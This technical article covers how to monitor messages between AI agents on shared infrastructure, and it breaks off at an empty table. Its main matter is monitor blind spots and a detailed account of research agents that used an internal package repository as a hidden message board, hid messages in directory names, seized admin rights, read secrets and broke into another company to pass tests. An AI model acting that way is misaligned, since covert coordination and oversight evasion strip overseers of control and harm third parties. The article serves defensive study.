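# Monitoring Communication Between AI Agents That Share Infrastructure

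## How agents on the same infrastructure exchange messages

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, so the model can use tools (to run a command, edit a file or search the web) as well as answer in text. Companies now run many agents side by side, and those agents exchange requests, findings and files. Monitoring this communication means recording which agent sent what to which other agent, and in some designs holding or stopping a message before it arrives. For ordinary software, security teams do much of this work at the edge of a network, where a gateway inspects, logs or blocks the traffic that passes through it. This perimeter monitoring can miss messages between agents on the same machine, because those messages don't have to cross a network boundary.

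### The parts of the system

A language model only turns text into more text. The agent framework, which many engineers call a "harness", is the software that builds the model's prompts and executes its tool calls. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The framework builds a prompt from instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model server, which runs the model. The server returns either a final answer or a tool call, such as a shell command. The framework executes any tool call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, until the model returns an answer with no tool call. Codex sends the whole conversation with every request, so the model server receives anything that enters an agent's conversation, and receives it again at each later step until the framework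 condenses the history to save space.

The framework is a program, and a running program is a process with its own memory, which other processes cannot ordinarily read. When an agent runs a shell command, the framework starts another process. Processes reach files, the network and one another by making system calls, which are requests to the kernel, the core of the operating system.

The host is the physical or virtual machine on which one or more agents' programs run. A virtual machine is also a guest on another machine, where a program called a hypervisor runs the guests and keeps them apart. Each guest has its own kernel. Operators usually confine an agent's commands to a restricted environment called a sandbox. The sandbox may be a full virtual machine or something lighter, such as a container, which has its own file system but uses the host's kernel. It does not have to enclose the whole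 agent. In Codex, according to Bolin, the sandbox covers only the built-in shell tool, and tools that the user connects from other programs must enforce their own limits.

Agents also depend on shared services, which are internal systems that several agents can reach. Examples include package repositories (from which programs download software components), databases, caches and file stores.

### One message along seven paths

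Suppose agent A is running a test suite and is missing a file that agent B has. A's model produces the text "the test file is missing, send it", and that text has to get into the input of B's model. The operator may have provided a path for such messages, which is called a sanctioned channel. Any other path that works is unsanctioned, though it often uses the same mechanisms.

The shortest path between two agents is a function call. If both run in one process, the framework moves text from one agent's output to the other's prompt within its own memory. Google's *Introduction to A2A*, part of the documentation for its Agent Development Kit, describes "local sub-agents" of this kind, which communicate directly in memory with no network overhead. The kernel takes no part in this transfer and handles only the framework's connections to the model server before and after it.

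When B runs as a separate process, A's framework can reach it through a pipe, a channel through which the kernel passes bytes from one process to another. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools and data sources, uses pipes in its local mode. Under MCP's *stdio* specification (2026), the client (here A's framework) launches the server (the program that offers the tool) as a subprocess, writes requests to its standard input and reads replies from its standard output, with one structured text message per line. *Transport Protocol and Message Format*, from oneM2M, a standards body for connected devices, also describes this mode as connecting processes on the same machine. For the missing file, the server would be a small program wrapped around B. A's framework would send it a tool call with the sentence as its argument, and the wrapper would run B and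 return the file as the result.

MCP connects an agent to a tool, so it is only loosely suited to conversation between agents. The server cannot send the first request, so if agent A is the client and agent B is behind the server, B can reply to A but cannot contact A first. Each client also launches its own subprocess, so two agents with the same local server in their settings get separate copies of it. To pass a message between them, those copies need something they can both reach, such as a file or a database. Local exchanges also leave little record, and what remains depends on the client and server programs. The server may write diagnostic text to a separate stream, which the client can capture, forward or ignore. The July 2026 revision deprecates the protocol's own logging feature in favour of that stream or OpenTelemetry, a general standard for recording what programs do (Model Context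 Protocol, 2026).

A local socket connects processes that did not start one another. On Linux and macOS it is usually a Unix domain socket, an address on the machine where one process listens and others connect. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, gained a messaging feature built on these sockets in the first week of August 2026, according to its release notes (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's *Message your other Claude Code sessions* describes how the feature works. Each session registers itself in files on disk and opens an inbox socket. To send a message from session A to session B, A's model calls one tool to list the reachable sessions and another to send the text. Session B reads the message between two tool calls, or starts a new turn if it was idle. The model can send a message unprompted, for example after a change that affects another session's work.

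Messages between sessions on the same machine are delivered without passing through Anthropic's servers, while messages to a session on another machine do pass through them. An optional setting requires the user to approve every message that leaves the machine, but it doesn't affect messages between local sessions. Even a message delivered locally is then sent to whichever model server the receiving session uses, as part of that session's next prompt.

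Two processes can communicate through shared memory, a region that the kernel makes available to both at their request. They then read and write the region directly, without the kernel handling each message. A program that A launched could write the sentence there, and a program that B launched could read and print it. B's framework would then feed the printed line to B's model. In writing about agents, "shared memory" often refers instead to a store of notes, kept in a file or a shared service, that several agents consult through a tool.

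Agents that work together on purpose often exchange messages through files. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes an experimental feature in which each agent's mailbox is a file on disk. The framework reports a message as sent only after it has been written to the recipient's file, so even teammates that run in a single process write their messages to disk. When the session ends, Claude Code deletes the team's directory, including the mailboxes, but keeps the task list. *Agent Team Work Zone* (2026) describes an add-on that aims to keep a durable record. Each message is a text file that lists a sender, a recipient and a status. The filename gives the author and the time to the minute, and the sender later archives the file. The agents write these files themselves, so the files form a readable audit trail only as long as the agents follow the convention.

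Agents can communicate through a shared service without connecting to each other. One agent stores an entry and another retrieves it later, even if nobody intended the service for communication. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) tested interdependent agents with access to a store that was not described to them as shared. When the agents had the store in common, they succeeded jointly in at least 47 of 50 test worlds; when each had a private store with the same interface, they never did. Joint success also never occurred in the main study's 1,214 valid worlds in which no agent read another's entry. These results show that information passed through the store and affected the outcome, but not that agents wrote in order to be read. Some results suggest otherwise, since under one version of the instructions GPT-6 Astra wrote to the store in all 50 worlds whether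 or not any other agent could see it. For monitoring, the paper's practical lesson is that any cache, scratch directory or memory service that several agents can reach counts as a communication channel by default.

Perimeter monitoring relies on agents communicating through network requests. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, standardises these requests for agents from different makers. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains the exchange. B publishes an agent card, a small file that states what it can do, where to reach it and how to authenticate. A's framework fetches the card and sends A's message. B's side usually opens a task with an identifier and a state, such as "working" or "completed", and returns an artifact, in this case the missing file. A2A treats the other agent as opaque, so A learns nothing about B's tools, memory, model or plans. A log of A2A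 traffic therefore contains the request and the result, but not how B produced the result.

Agents use MCP to call tools and A2A to delegate work to other agents, though a single server may support both. The Agentic AI Foundation now hosts both protocols. Its *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) announced A2A's move to the foundation in August, after the protocol's first stable version in March 2026.

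A request sent over a network protocol may never leave the machine. Ghumare's code samples, for example, run at 127.0.0.1, the loopback address, which a machine uses to connect to itself. The kernel handles those packets within the host. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has no headers in its local mode, but in its network mode it copies selected fields of each message into the headers of the web request so that a checkpoint along the way can inspect and route the request without reading its body.

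| Path | Does the kernel handle each message? | Does it touch a network? | Does the path itself leave a lasting record? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function call in one process | No | No | No |
| Pipe to a subprocess (MCP's local mode) | Yes | No | No; the data is gone once read |
| Local socket | Yes | No | No; the receiving session may keep a transcript |
| Shared memory | No, only the setup | No | No, unless a file lies behind it |
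| File | Usually | No, unless the folder is on network storage | Yes, until someone deletes or overwrites it |
| Entry in a shared service | Yes, on each agent's host | Usually; not if the service runs on the same host | Yes, for as long as the service keeps the entry |
| Network request to the same host (loopback) | Yes | Only the host's internal loopback | No, unless one end logs it |
| Network request to another host (A2A's usual case) | Yes | Yes | No, unless one end or a gateway logs it |

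A "yes" in the kernel column means that a monitor in the kernel would have an event to record, but by default nobody records it. The table leaves out covert channels, which carry information through something not meant for communication.

Even a complete record of messages may not reliably show who sent each one. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) points out that when two processes communicate through a pipe or a message queue, the kernel can reliably identify which process sent what. But the sender of a message between agents is a label that the framework attaches without authenticating it. If five agents run in one process, the kernel attributes everything they do to that process, and only the framework can tell them apart. In Claude Code's messaging between sessions, a message from a subagent (a helper that runs inside a session) arrives under the session's name, and the subagent's own name appears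 only in the text.

### Agents on one host and agents that share a service

The phrase "on the same infrastructure" covers two conditions, and a gateway fails to monitor agents' messages for a different reason in each.

Agents on one host can use every path in the table. Most of those paths don't use a network, so a gateway has no traffic to inspect on them. The messages may be plain ("the test file is missing, send it"), so a monitor placed where it can see them could easily read them.

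Agents on separate hosts that share a service send their messages across a network, but each message takes the form of ordinary use of the service, with agent A uploading an item and agent B downloading it. A gateway between the agents and the service may log every request without recording anything that looks like a conversation. A's host has a record of the upload and B's host has a record of the download, but only the service, or a gateway that all the traffic passes through, has both. In the best-documented case, METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI models, reported that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated from one another sent more than 70,000 messages and files through an internal package repository in mid-2026.

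Whether two agents can communicate depends on which files, sockets and services both can reach. Running on the same machine is only a rough guide. Claude Code sessions, for example, find one another through files on disk, so two sessions inside the same container can exchange messages through Claude Code's messaging feature, but a session inside a container and one outside it cannot, even on the same computer. An operator therefore has to list the files, sockets and services that both agents can reach, and a network diagram will show only some of them.

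### Three reasons to monitor, and what each assumes

Most existing tools for recording what agents do were built for debugging, to help developers find out why a team of agents was slow or gave a wrong answer. In *AgentSight*, Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) followed six Claude Code subagents on a software project and found that they lost time waiting for one another and retrying on files that another agent had locked. For debugging, developers can treat the agents as cooperative because the agents have no reason to avoid the log. A gap in the log is then a bug, and the framework's records are usually enough.

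Security teams worry about hijacked agents, which have read hostile instructions in a web page or a tool's output and now act on them. Zheng and colleagues' tool flagged a hijacked coding agent by comparing what the agent did on the machine with the task it had been given, although that was a single staged case. Shapira (2026), a co-founder of a security vendor, argues in *AI Agents Are Talking, Are You Listening?* that a hijacked agent produces no detectable anomaly, because it keeps passing context to the next agent in the chain and only the control of that context has changed. That claim is too strong, but volume and timing will not reveal a hijacked agent, because agents normally touch many systems in quick succession. Security monitoring cannot rely on what the agent reports about itself. It can often still trust the framework, unless the attacker can run code that alters the framework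 or its logs.

Oversight in the strict sense deals with agents that coordinate against their instructions without an outside attacker. After the 2026 incident, OpenAI wrote that highly capable agents can now "collaborate through unapproved channels" where proper safeguards are missing. Monitoring in this case cannot rely on the agents' cooperation. They may use an unrecorded path, disguise a message as routine work, or change a log that they have permission to write. They may do so without being hostile, since an agent trying to finish its task may use any data store it can reach. The record therefore has to come from a component the agents cannot bypass or edit.

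In Claude Code, Anthropic instructs the model never to ask another session for an action that its own permissions would block. This rule works only if the agent complies. In auto mode, a classifier also reviews each message between teammates before delivery and can block it whatever the sender's intentions. The review covers messages sent through the messaging tool, but the framework treats a note that one agent leaves for another in a project file as an ordinary file edit.

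Zheng and colleagues say their design observes an agent at boundaries it has to cross, the kernel and the network, instead of trusting it to cooperate. They note that a single shell command escapes a log kept by the framework. However, as the table shows, a function call between two agents in one process crosses neither boundary. Their method would catch a message passed this way only later, when the framework sends it to the model server.

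### Where a monitor could stand

The central question is whether monitoring has to sit inside the host. A monitor there is close to the messages, including those that never reach a network. It is also close to the agents, which run commands on the same machine and may be able to disable it or feed it false records. A monitor outside the host is harder for them to tamper with, but it works only with what leaves. The answer may differ between debugging, security and oversight, and between agents that share a machine and agents that share only a service. An observation point is any place in the system where a monitor can record a message or its traces, and there are six main candidates:

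- the network gateway, on a path between hosts or between a host and the outside world;
- the agent framework, in the program that builds each agent's prompt and runs its tool calls;
- the host's operating system, in the kernel that the agents' processes have in common;
- the sandbox and the hypervisor, at the wall around the environment in which an agent's commands run;
- the shared service, in the repository, database or cache that holds the entries;
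- the model server, where every prompt arrives and every output begins.

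## What gateways and network sensors can and cannot see

*Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (Scarfone and Mell, 2007), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes network-based from host-based monitoring tools. Network-based tools analyse the traffic on part of a network, and a single sensor often covers hundreds or thousands of machines. A host-based tool runs on one machine, where it follows processes, logs, file changes and network traffic, and can read data before the machine encrypts it. For organisations choosing between software on the machine and an appliance in front of it, the guide generally favours the software because it has direct access to activity on the machine. NIST has not replaced the guide, and retired a 2012 draft revision without finalising it.

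An agent gateway is a network-based tool that agents connect to deliberately. It can therefore read their requests in full, which gives it a large advantage over an ordinary sensor.

### How an agent gateway handles a request

Suppose agent A still needs the missing test file, and agent B now runs on another host. A's framework sends its A2A request to the gateway instead of to B. The framework's encrypted connection ends at the gateway, so the gateway can read the request in plain text. Google Cloud's *Agent Gateway overview* describes one such product, which manages encrypted connections, translates between protocols and applies policy checks to all the traffic it handles.

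The gateway then identifies the caller. The *Security* page of agentgateway, an open-source gateway, lists API keys and signed tokens among the ways to do this. Google Cloud gives each agent its own cryptographically authenticated identity and bases its authorisation decisions on it. *Nexus* (2026), a design for connecting agents across clouds and devices, also verifies the agent's tenant, the administrative group that governs its access and resource limits. The gateway can only distinguish agents that have different credentials, so if five agents share one key, the log shows them as one caller.

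Next, the gateway parses the message. From an MCP request it can extract the tool's name and arguments, which might show a request to read a particular file. From an A2A request it can extract the task and the text that A wrote. Unlike MCP calls, A2A tasks have states, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that these let an operator place a check on the whole task.

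The gateway compares the parsed request with its policy. In *Nexus*, a deny rule rejects the request even if a weaker rule would allow it. *Nexus* also limits how many requests an agent can make and how many can run at once. Google Cloud's *IAM Access policies overview* describes how operators write rules that refer to registered destinations by name and to unregistered ones by host and path. Simple checks like these take little time. *Governed MCP* (2026) timed similar ones in a gateway that sits in the kernel instead of on the network. Matching a call against the tool's declared format took 0.10 microseconds, checking the agent's level of trust took 1.15, and enforcing a rate limit took 0.02. Judging what a message means takes more computation because it usually requires another model.

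Finally, the gateway logs the request and forwards it. The production gateway in *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026) authenticates to the destination on the agent's behalf, so each tool server doesn't have to handle many kinds of login. But the destination may no longer learn which agent made the request. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) describes the same problem when a database sits behind an MCP server. The database receives requests under the server's identity, with no information about the agent that started them. The gateway's log may then be the only record that connects the agent to the request. *Nexus* partly solves this for requests between organisations. It can attach a short-lived signed statement that lets the receiving router verify the caller and check that nobody has changed the request.

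A gateway that logs message bodies would store A's identity, the time of the request, B's address, the request itself ("the test file is missing, send it") and B's reply. No other network monitor gives such a complete record.

### Sensors, proxies and sidecars

A passive network sensor works on a copy of the traffic, taken from a switch port or a cable tap. It assembles the packets into connections and compares them with known attacks and with normal behaviour. According to Scarfone and Mell, its log typically includes the time, the addresses and ports at both ends, the protocol, the number of bytes and any payload it could decode. Because the sensor has only a copy, it usually has no reliable way to stop a message. It may also drop packets under heavy load, and a busy switch may stop copying some of the traffic.

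Encryption hides the payload from a passive sensor, but the sensor can still see the addresses, timing and volume of the traffic, and it can analyse how the two sides set up the connection. That set-up has traditionally included the server's name in readable form. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) notes that a recent standard, Encrypted Client Hello, now hides the name too, although the server's address and the DNS lookup before the connection may still reveal it.

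Encrypted traffic still leaks information through the size and timing of its packets. Canale and Soulis cite one study that reconstructed 27% of AI assistants' responses and inferred the topic of 53%. Another identified which agent had produced a stream of traffic with an F1 score of 0.866 (the score combines missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect). These results could help an eavesdropper, but they are of limited use to an operator who needs to know what one agent told another. The method requires trained models and a capture point on the network path, and it gives a probability without identifying the process or the user.

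An outbound proxy is a program that makes requests to other machines on an agent's behalf. In a post for the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which hosts open-source infrastructure projects, an engineer used the web server NGINX as the proxy for an agent called OpenClaw. The proxy checks the destination of each request against a list, which in the demonstration allowed only two websites. It then records the request as a span, which is one timed step in the record of a task. In this setup, firewall rules drop all other outbound traffic, so the agent cannot bypass the proxy. When an agent makes an encrypted web request through an ordinary outbound proxy, the proxy can read the destination and measure the amount of data, but it cannot read the content or tell which page was requested. To see those, the operator has to configure the agent's machine to accept the proxy's own certificate, so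 that the proxy can decrypt the traffic and encrypt it again.

A sidecar is a small proxy that runs beside a single program. In a service mesh, every program has one, and the platform redirects the program's network traffic through it. The sidecar applies policy, logs the request and usually encrypts it for the sidecar at the other end. It can read a message that the program hands over in plain text, while a sensor on the network between the two sidecars cannot. If the program encrypts the message itself, the sidecar can see little more than the sensor can. Like the kernel, it can identify the program but not the individual agents in it.

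### Why a gateway can miss a message

Some messages, such as those between Claude Code sessions on the same machine, never enter the network, so even a better gateway could not see them. If the receiving agent's model also runs on that machine, the agent's later request to the model server stays there too. Canale and Soulis note that such an agent generates no external model traffic.

Other messages travel over a network but take an internal route that bypasses the gateway. Engineers met this problem when companies began to run many virtual machines on one computer. NIST's *Guide to Security for Full Virtualization Technologies* gives the example of a public web server and an internal database on separate computers, with a monitor on the switch between them. If the company moves both onto one hypervisor and connects them through its virtual network, the monitor on the physical switch no longer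 receives their traffic. NIST's *Secure Virtual Network Configuration for VM Protection* explains that the sending machine's packets go to a virtual switch inside the hypervisor. If the receiving machine is on the same host, the packets can leave through another port on that switch.

The operator can send this traffic out to a physical firewall and back, which engineers call hairpinning. This lets the company keep its existing tools, but it slows the traffic, and staff have to update the firewall's information whenever virtual machines move. Hairpinning also applies only to packets, so if two agents in separate virtual machines exchange notes through a shared folder, they may send nothing that the firewall would recognise as a message between them.

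A message can also pass through the gateway and look like permitted use. If a gateway sat in front of a package repository like the one OpenAI's agents used in mid-2026, a rule that allows agents to upload and download packages would allow the messages too.

Canale and Soulis studied the related problem of how a company can find AI agents that employees run on their work computers without approval. They sorted the agents into nine classes, from commercial coding agents to home-made scripts, and the evidence into six layers: the program's identity, its running processes, its network connections, its installation records, its configuration and its history. On their test computer, Claude Code left evidence in all six layers. A home-made Python agent left evidence in only two, a connection to a model provider and a command shell. In either case, a network sensor would have detected only the connection,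 without the name of the process that opened it. It would have detected nothing from a laptop away from the company's network.

The researchers also built "behavioural twins" of their agents. A twin runs the same script, with the same shell and pattern of connections, but connects to a service unrelated to AI. Two simple detection rules, based on the process tree and the presence of connections, flagged every twin as an agent. The researchers' own detector flagged none of the twins and found every agent in most runs, because it also identified the service at the other end. The test covered only 12 synthetic agents, three AI components and nine ordinary workloads on one workstation, so it can't rank detectors in general. But the two rules that failed had more information than a network sensor, which can't see the process tree.

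Identifying the service would not help much in detecting messages passed through a package repository, because agents download both messages and legitimate packages from the same service. To tell them apart, a monitor would need to read the contents and have some standard for what a legitimate package looks like. A gateway that decrypts the traffic can read the contents, but someone who understands the service has to supply the standard.

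### How many of an agent's actions a gateway checks

Vendors often describe a gateway as a checkpoint for everything an agent does, and *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) tests how far that is true. It lists 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect, including a tool call over the web, a call to a local tool server through a pipe, a direct network connection and a file operation. It pairs each path with each of eight designs for controlling the agent: one with no control, three built around a gateway, three with checks inside the agent framework and one with checks in the kernel. For each pair, it determines whether the control would check the action, some other mechanism would block it, or the action would take effect unchecked.

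| Where the control sits | Paths checked, out of 15 | Paths blocked by other means | Paths that depend on the set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway for web tool calls | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| The same, with all other outbound traffic blocked | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| The same, with local tool servers also routed through the gateway | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Agent framework, with or without a gateway in front | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Kernel | 13 | 0 | 1 |

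Every design except the one in the kernel misses five paths: operations the framework's process performs directly, requests to a helper program on the same machine, jobs handed to a scheduler, processes that keep running after a tool call ends, and requests a tool server sends back to the framework. The kernel design would catch the scheduled jobs only if the control watches the right events. Adding a gateway to checks in the framework gives the operator more detail about some tool calls but closes none of these five gaps.

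The figures in the table come from analysis of the designs. To test them, Toyoda and colleagues replayed 15 fixed actions that covered four of the paths. No language model took part, so every run performed the same actions. Before each run, the researchers checked that the control was working by confirming that it refused a forbidden action. A separate sensor in the kernel recorded what happened, and they compared its record with the control's log. They ran all eight designs on an agent framework called Pi, then repeated the basic gateway test on OpenClaw and got identical counts. The gateways came from Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit and the agentgateway project. Pi supplied the permission checks and policy engine, and a research system called ActPlane supplied the checks in the kernel.

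The basic gateway checked only the web tool calls. When the researchers blocked all other outbound traffic, the two direct network connections failed, and the kernel sensor confirmed this. Checks in the framework and a gateway in front together covered all seven tool calls. The remaining eight actions, including file writes, new processes and access to credentials, took effect without a check.

ActPlane, by contrast, checked seven of those eight actions but missed the eighth, a network transmission, and all seven tool calls. Neither arrangement checked even half of the 15 actions, but together they checked 14. ActPlane also fell well short of the 13 paths in the table, because a control in the kernel checks only the events its developers chose to intercept. The table's last row is therefore better read as an upper limit than as what an operator would get from a product today.

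The results measure coverage, not security. An action counts as checked if it passes through the control, even if the control makes the wrong decision, and 11 of the 15 paths went untested. Toyoda and colleagues analysed a single agent, and argued that the analysis extends to several because agents interact through network interfaces. That argument leaves out agents on one host, which often interact through pipes, files or memory. The list of paths still gives some guidance. A message that an agent leaves in a file is a file write, which none of the tested gateways checked. Whether a gateway checks a request to a helper agent depends on how the operator has connected the two agents.

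### The case for a gateway

Gateways are still a reasonable choice despite these gaps, especially for oversight, because an agent can tamper with a monitor on its own host more easily than with a gateway on a separate machine. Even an agent that can run any command on its host can't switch off the gateway or edit a log stored elsewhere unless it also has access to the machine involved.

Gateways are also easy to add. The operator changes where the framework sends its requests, without changing the model or its tools. On Google Cloud's managed platforms, agents' traffic goes through the gateway automatically. Many products are available, and *GatewayBench* (2026) compared seven for MCP alone. Because requests have to pass through the gateway, it can hold or refuse them as well as record them, whereas a passive sensor usually raises an alert after the message has arrived.

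An operator can close some of the gaps by blocking all other outbound traffic, so that agents have to use the gateway to reach anything off the host. The block has to be somewhere the agent cannot change it. In the NGINX demonstration, the proxy and the agent ran on the same single-machine cluster, which is convenient for a test but loses much of the separation that makes a gateway attractive. CNCF also acknowledges that the proxy itself needs protection, and that restricting where an agent can connect doesn't reveal what the agent intends.

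Forced routing works only on traffic that the block can stop, so it does not cover shared files or function calls. Operators can extend it by routing local tool servers through the gateway or by making agents exchange messages through a central message broker. In the analysis by Toyoda and colleagues, routing local tool servers through the gateway raised the number of checked paths from one to three. Either step helps only as far as the operator also closes the local paths that agents could use instead.

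## Messages passed through a shared service: OpenAI, May to July 2026

In the first half of 2026, many agents in OpenAI's research environment had no internet access, and one of the few services they could reach was an internal package repository. From May to July, agents used that repository as a message board. OpenAI's security tools raised three alerts during those months, but none was about the messages. The agents had broken into another company's systems before anyone stopped them.

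### One sandbox per run and one repository for all

OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes a service that gave each training or testing run its own container. Inside it, the agent had tools such as a shell, Python and a browser. OpenAI controlled the container's network access separately and varied it by task. Some runs had no internet access, while others could load web pages through a central cache that enforced OpenAI's rules. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's shorter public account, adds that in most of these runs the company intended its agents to work without contact with one another.

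Many agents still needed to install software. To keep containers from contacting public registries, OpenAI ran its own copy of Artifactory, JFrog's package repository. Artifactory had internet access so that it could fetch packages, and it kept copies for later requests. Many runs logged in to it with the same credential.

This design separated the agents' programs and network connections, but not the storage behind the one service they shared. The shared credential let agents write files as well as download packages, so they could leave notes without exploiting a software flaw. Artifactory also does not hide its users' activity from one another, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Agents looking through the cache could see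 what others had fetched, and some concluded that other agents were running in parallel.

OpenAI had designed the environment partly to avoid "insufficient attribution or visibility into a model's network actions". The shared credential worked against that aim, because many agents appeared as one user in the repository.

### Three alerts and one early observation

On May 12, an agent in a training run needed a protein database file that it could not reach. It reasoned that another agent might have the file, so it left a note in Artifactory asking for an upload, though it did not expect this to work. The next day, other agents began to find such notes and add their own. OpenAI's account mentions no alert at this stage. The company later pieced these events together and identified an earlier file, which an agent had written on April 20 and which was not a message.

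An internal team was the first to notice, in late May, when it saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. By May 26, agents had found a flaw in Artifactory that let them send requests to outside sites, and they had relied partly on information from the board to do it. OpenAI does not name the tool the team used. The team's observations were accurate and came more than six weeks before the break-in, but they did not reach the people who would lead the security response in July.

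On June 27, a day after agents had gained administrator rights over Artifactory, a security monitoring tool raised the first alert. It had detected a port sweep, in which a program tries many network ports to find which accept connections. Responders traced the sweep to ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. They also found that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that the run could continue. OpenAI does not explain this advice. The staff may have mistaken the hostile activity for part of the test, since ExploitGym asks agents to attack software.

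Late on July 4, the agents' heavy use of Artifactory made it unavailable, and OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on July 5. Responders found a user account, repositories and plug-ins that nobody had authorised, and concluded that someone had taken administrator control of the service. They took it offline, kept a copy of its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. On July 6 they started a new instance, which blocked the flaw that had given agents administrator rights. New runs no longer received the shared credential.

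The new instance started empty, so the rebuild also wiped the message board. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* describes OpenAI as deleting the board, which suggests a deliberate act. According to OpenAI, its detection and response leaders did not know that the board existed or why it mattered, although on-call responders had identified it eight days earlier. The leaders treated the incident as a compromised server and repaired it. Agents in different sandboxes could still reach the same store, and OpenAI restarted the tests on July 7.

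By the afternoon of July 8, agents were exchanging messages again. This time they put each message in the name of a directory, which required no more permission than installing a package. A monitor that scanned only the contents of files would have missed these messages. OpenAI's account mentions no alert. The board that became the main one opened at about 23:00 UTC, and within three hours 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on it, not counting files.

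Over the next five days, agents regained internet access, found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public, and used them to enter the company's systems. Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets, and the agents were looking there for information that would help them pass their test. OpenAI reports no alert between July 5 and July 19, a period that covers the whole break-in.

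The alert of July 19 came at 12:03 UTC, after the monitoring tool detected unusual requests about identities and permissions, made under roles that belonged to Artifactory. Hugging Face had announced a break-in three days earlier, but at first nothing connected the two events. Responders traced the requests to ExploitGym and began stopping its runs at 17:37. In the five and a half hours between the alert and that response, agents read 956 secrets from a cloud store, including credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors. On July 20, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, contacted the company and learned that the two companies were probably investigating the same incident. They also disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages.

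All three automated alerts responded to side effects of the agents' activity: a port sweep, an outage and an unusual use of permissions. If the agents had only exchanged test answers, without scanning the network or overloading the server, they might never have triggered an alert. Better alerts would have solved only part of the problem, because staff had seen the board in late May and again on June 27. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in its public summary it wrote "should" instead of "could".

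### How large the board became

METR's totals of about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files cover only the main board, from July 8 to July 13. About 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, so most never took part.

The part of the cache that held the board contained about 20 million files and directories when OpenAI copied it on July 20. Roughly 1.2 million of them had names starting with the same two letters, the prefix the agents used for their messages. Most of these were fragments of files, because the agents had to split a file into hundreds or thousands of pieces to fit it into directory names. METR counted about 63,000 ordinary messages and 6,000 files. It also sampled the other 18.8 million entries and found that fewer than 5% looked like normal use of a package repository. Most came from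 agents trying to cheat on security tasks in other ways.

If that estimate is right, almost any check of the cache's contents would have revealed a problem by July 20. The chance that three entries picked at random would all look normal was less than 1 in 8,000. The estimate comes from an initial inspection of a sample that an AI model had selected, but it would have to be far off to change the conclusion. It does not show how early such a check would have worked, because the first messages were a tiny part of a busy cache.

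Agents were much more likely to join if they were working on tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These 198 tasks, some of which are probably impossible, make up 22% of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, but OpenAI found that they accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Agents with larger allowances for reasoning also joined more often. An operator with limited time could therefore check long runs on unsolved tasks first, although identifying those tasks takes many failed attempts.

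OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs for the model that drove the incident and measured how often agents communicated without permission. The overall rate stayed roughly constant while more serious cases, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply, so counting messages would have been a poor guide to the danger.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI blocked its research containers from using Artifactory on July 20 and later removed the service from that environment. It also required every run there to use a small virtual machine as its sandbox. These virtual machines had no outbound network access at first.

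In the longer term, OpenAI plans to put risky or untrusted code behind two independent layers of network control, one enforced by the sandbox and the other by the surrounding cluster of machines. An agent that breaks out of its sandbox would still face the second layer. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that agents can still reach. It is adding sensors on the hosts to detect agents that gain extra privileges, and decoys, called tripwires, that no legitimate task has a reason to touch. It is also expanding its monitoring of the agents' reasoning. New tools will let responders halt all runs of a given type at once.

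Removing Artifactory closed the channel the agents had used. But agents still need software packages, and any service that supplies packages could carry messages between agents if they can change what it stores. Host sensors and network controls would have helped more with the break-in than with the messages, because the messages looked like ordinary requests to an approved service.

The changes to OpenAI's procedures address what went wrong in June more directly. The company is writing rules for when staff must escalate concerns, including concerns about "unauthorized cross-agent or cross-run coordination". For the most severe alerts, responders must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On June 27 the responders had confirmed that the activity was real, so this rule would have required them to pause the run if OpenAI had classed the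 alert as one of the most severe. METR did not assess these measures, which were outside the scope of its investigation.

### How to monitor a shared service

A shared service handles both sides of an exchange, so it is the natural place to record which agent left a message and which received it. To do that, it must identify the agent that made each request.

The operator can give every run its own credential, which expires when the run ends, and have the service reject any request without one. Both measures matter because two days after OpenAI stopped issuing the shared credential on July 6, agents created message directories with requests that carried no credential. The service should also check that each request comes from the sandbox the credential belongs to, because agents repeatedly passed credentials to one another on the board.

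The names that agents give themselves are a weak way to identify a run. Any agent on OpenAI's board could post under any name, and one admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another and triggered an action on a server. Nineteen agents had published cryptographic keys by the end of July 13 so that others could check who had signed a message. But a signature proved only that the same key holder had written two messages, and did not show an investigator which run held the key.

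The service has to log reads as well as writes. A log of writes shows that a note exists, but not whether anyone received it. The log of reads must include requests to list a directory, since agents could read OpenAI's second board by asking for a list of names. The service should also log changes to an entry's descriptive fields, because METR found agents putting messages in those fields and in the names of web pages they had asked Artifactory to fetch.

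With these records, the operator can draw a graph of which agents could have informed which others. Each agent is a point, and an arrow runs from agent X to agent Y if X wrote an entry and Y later received the entry's name or contents. If several agents changed the entry, the arrow starts from the last one to change it before Y's request. Suppose a company's build team publishes packages in a repository and agents are only supposed to download them. One morning the log contains six lines.

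| Time | Who | Action |
|---|---|---|
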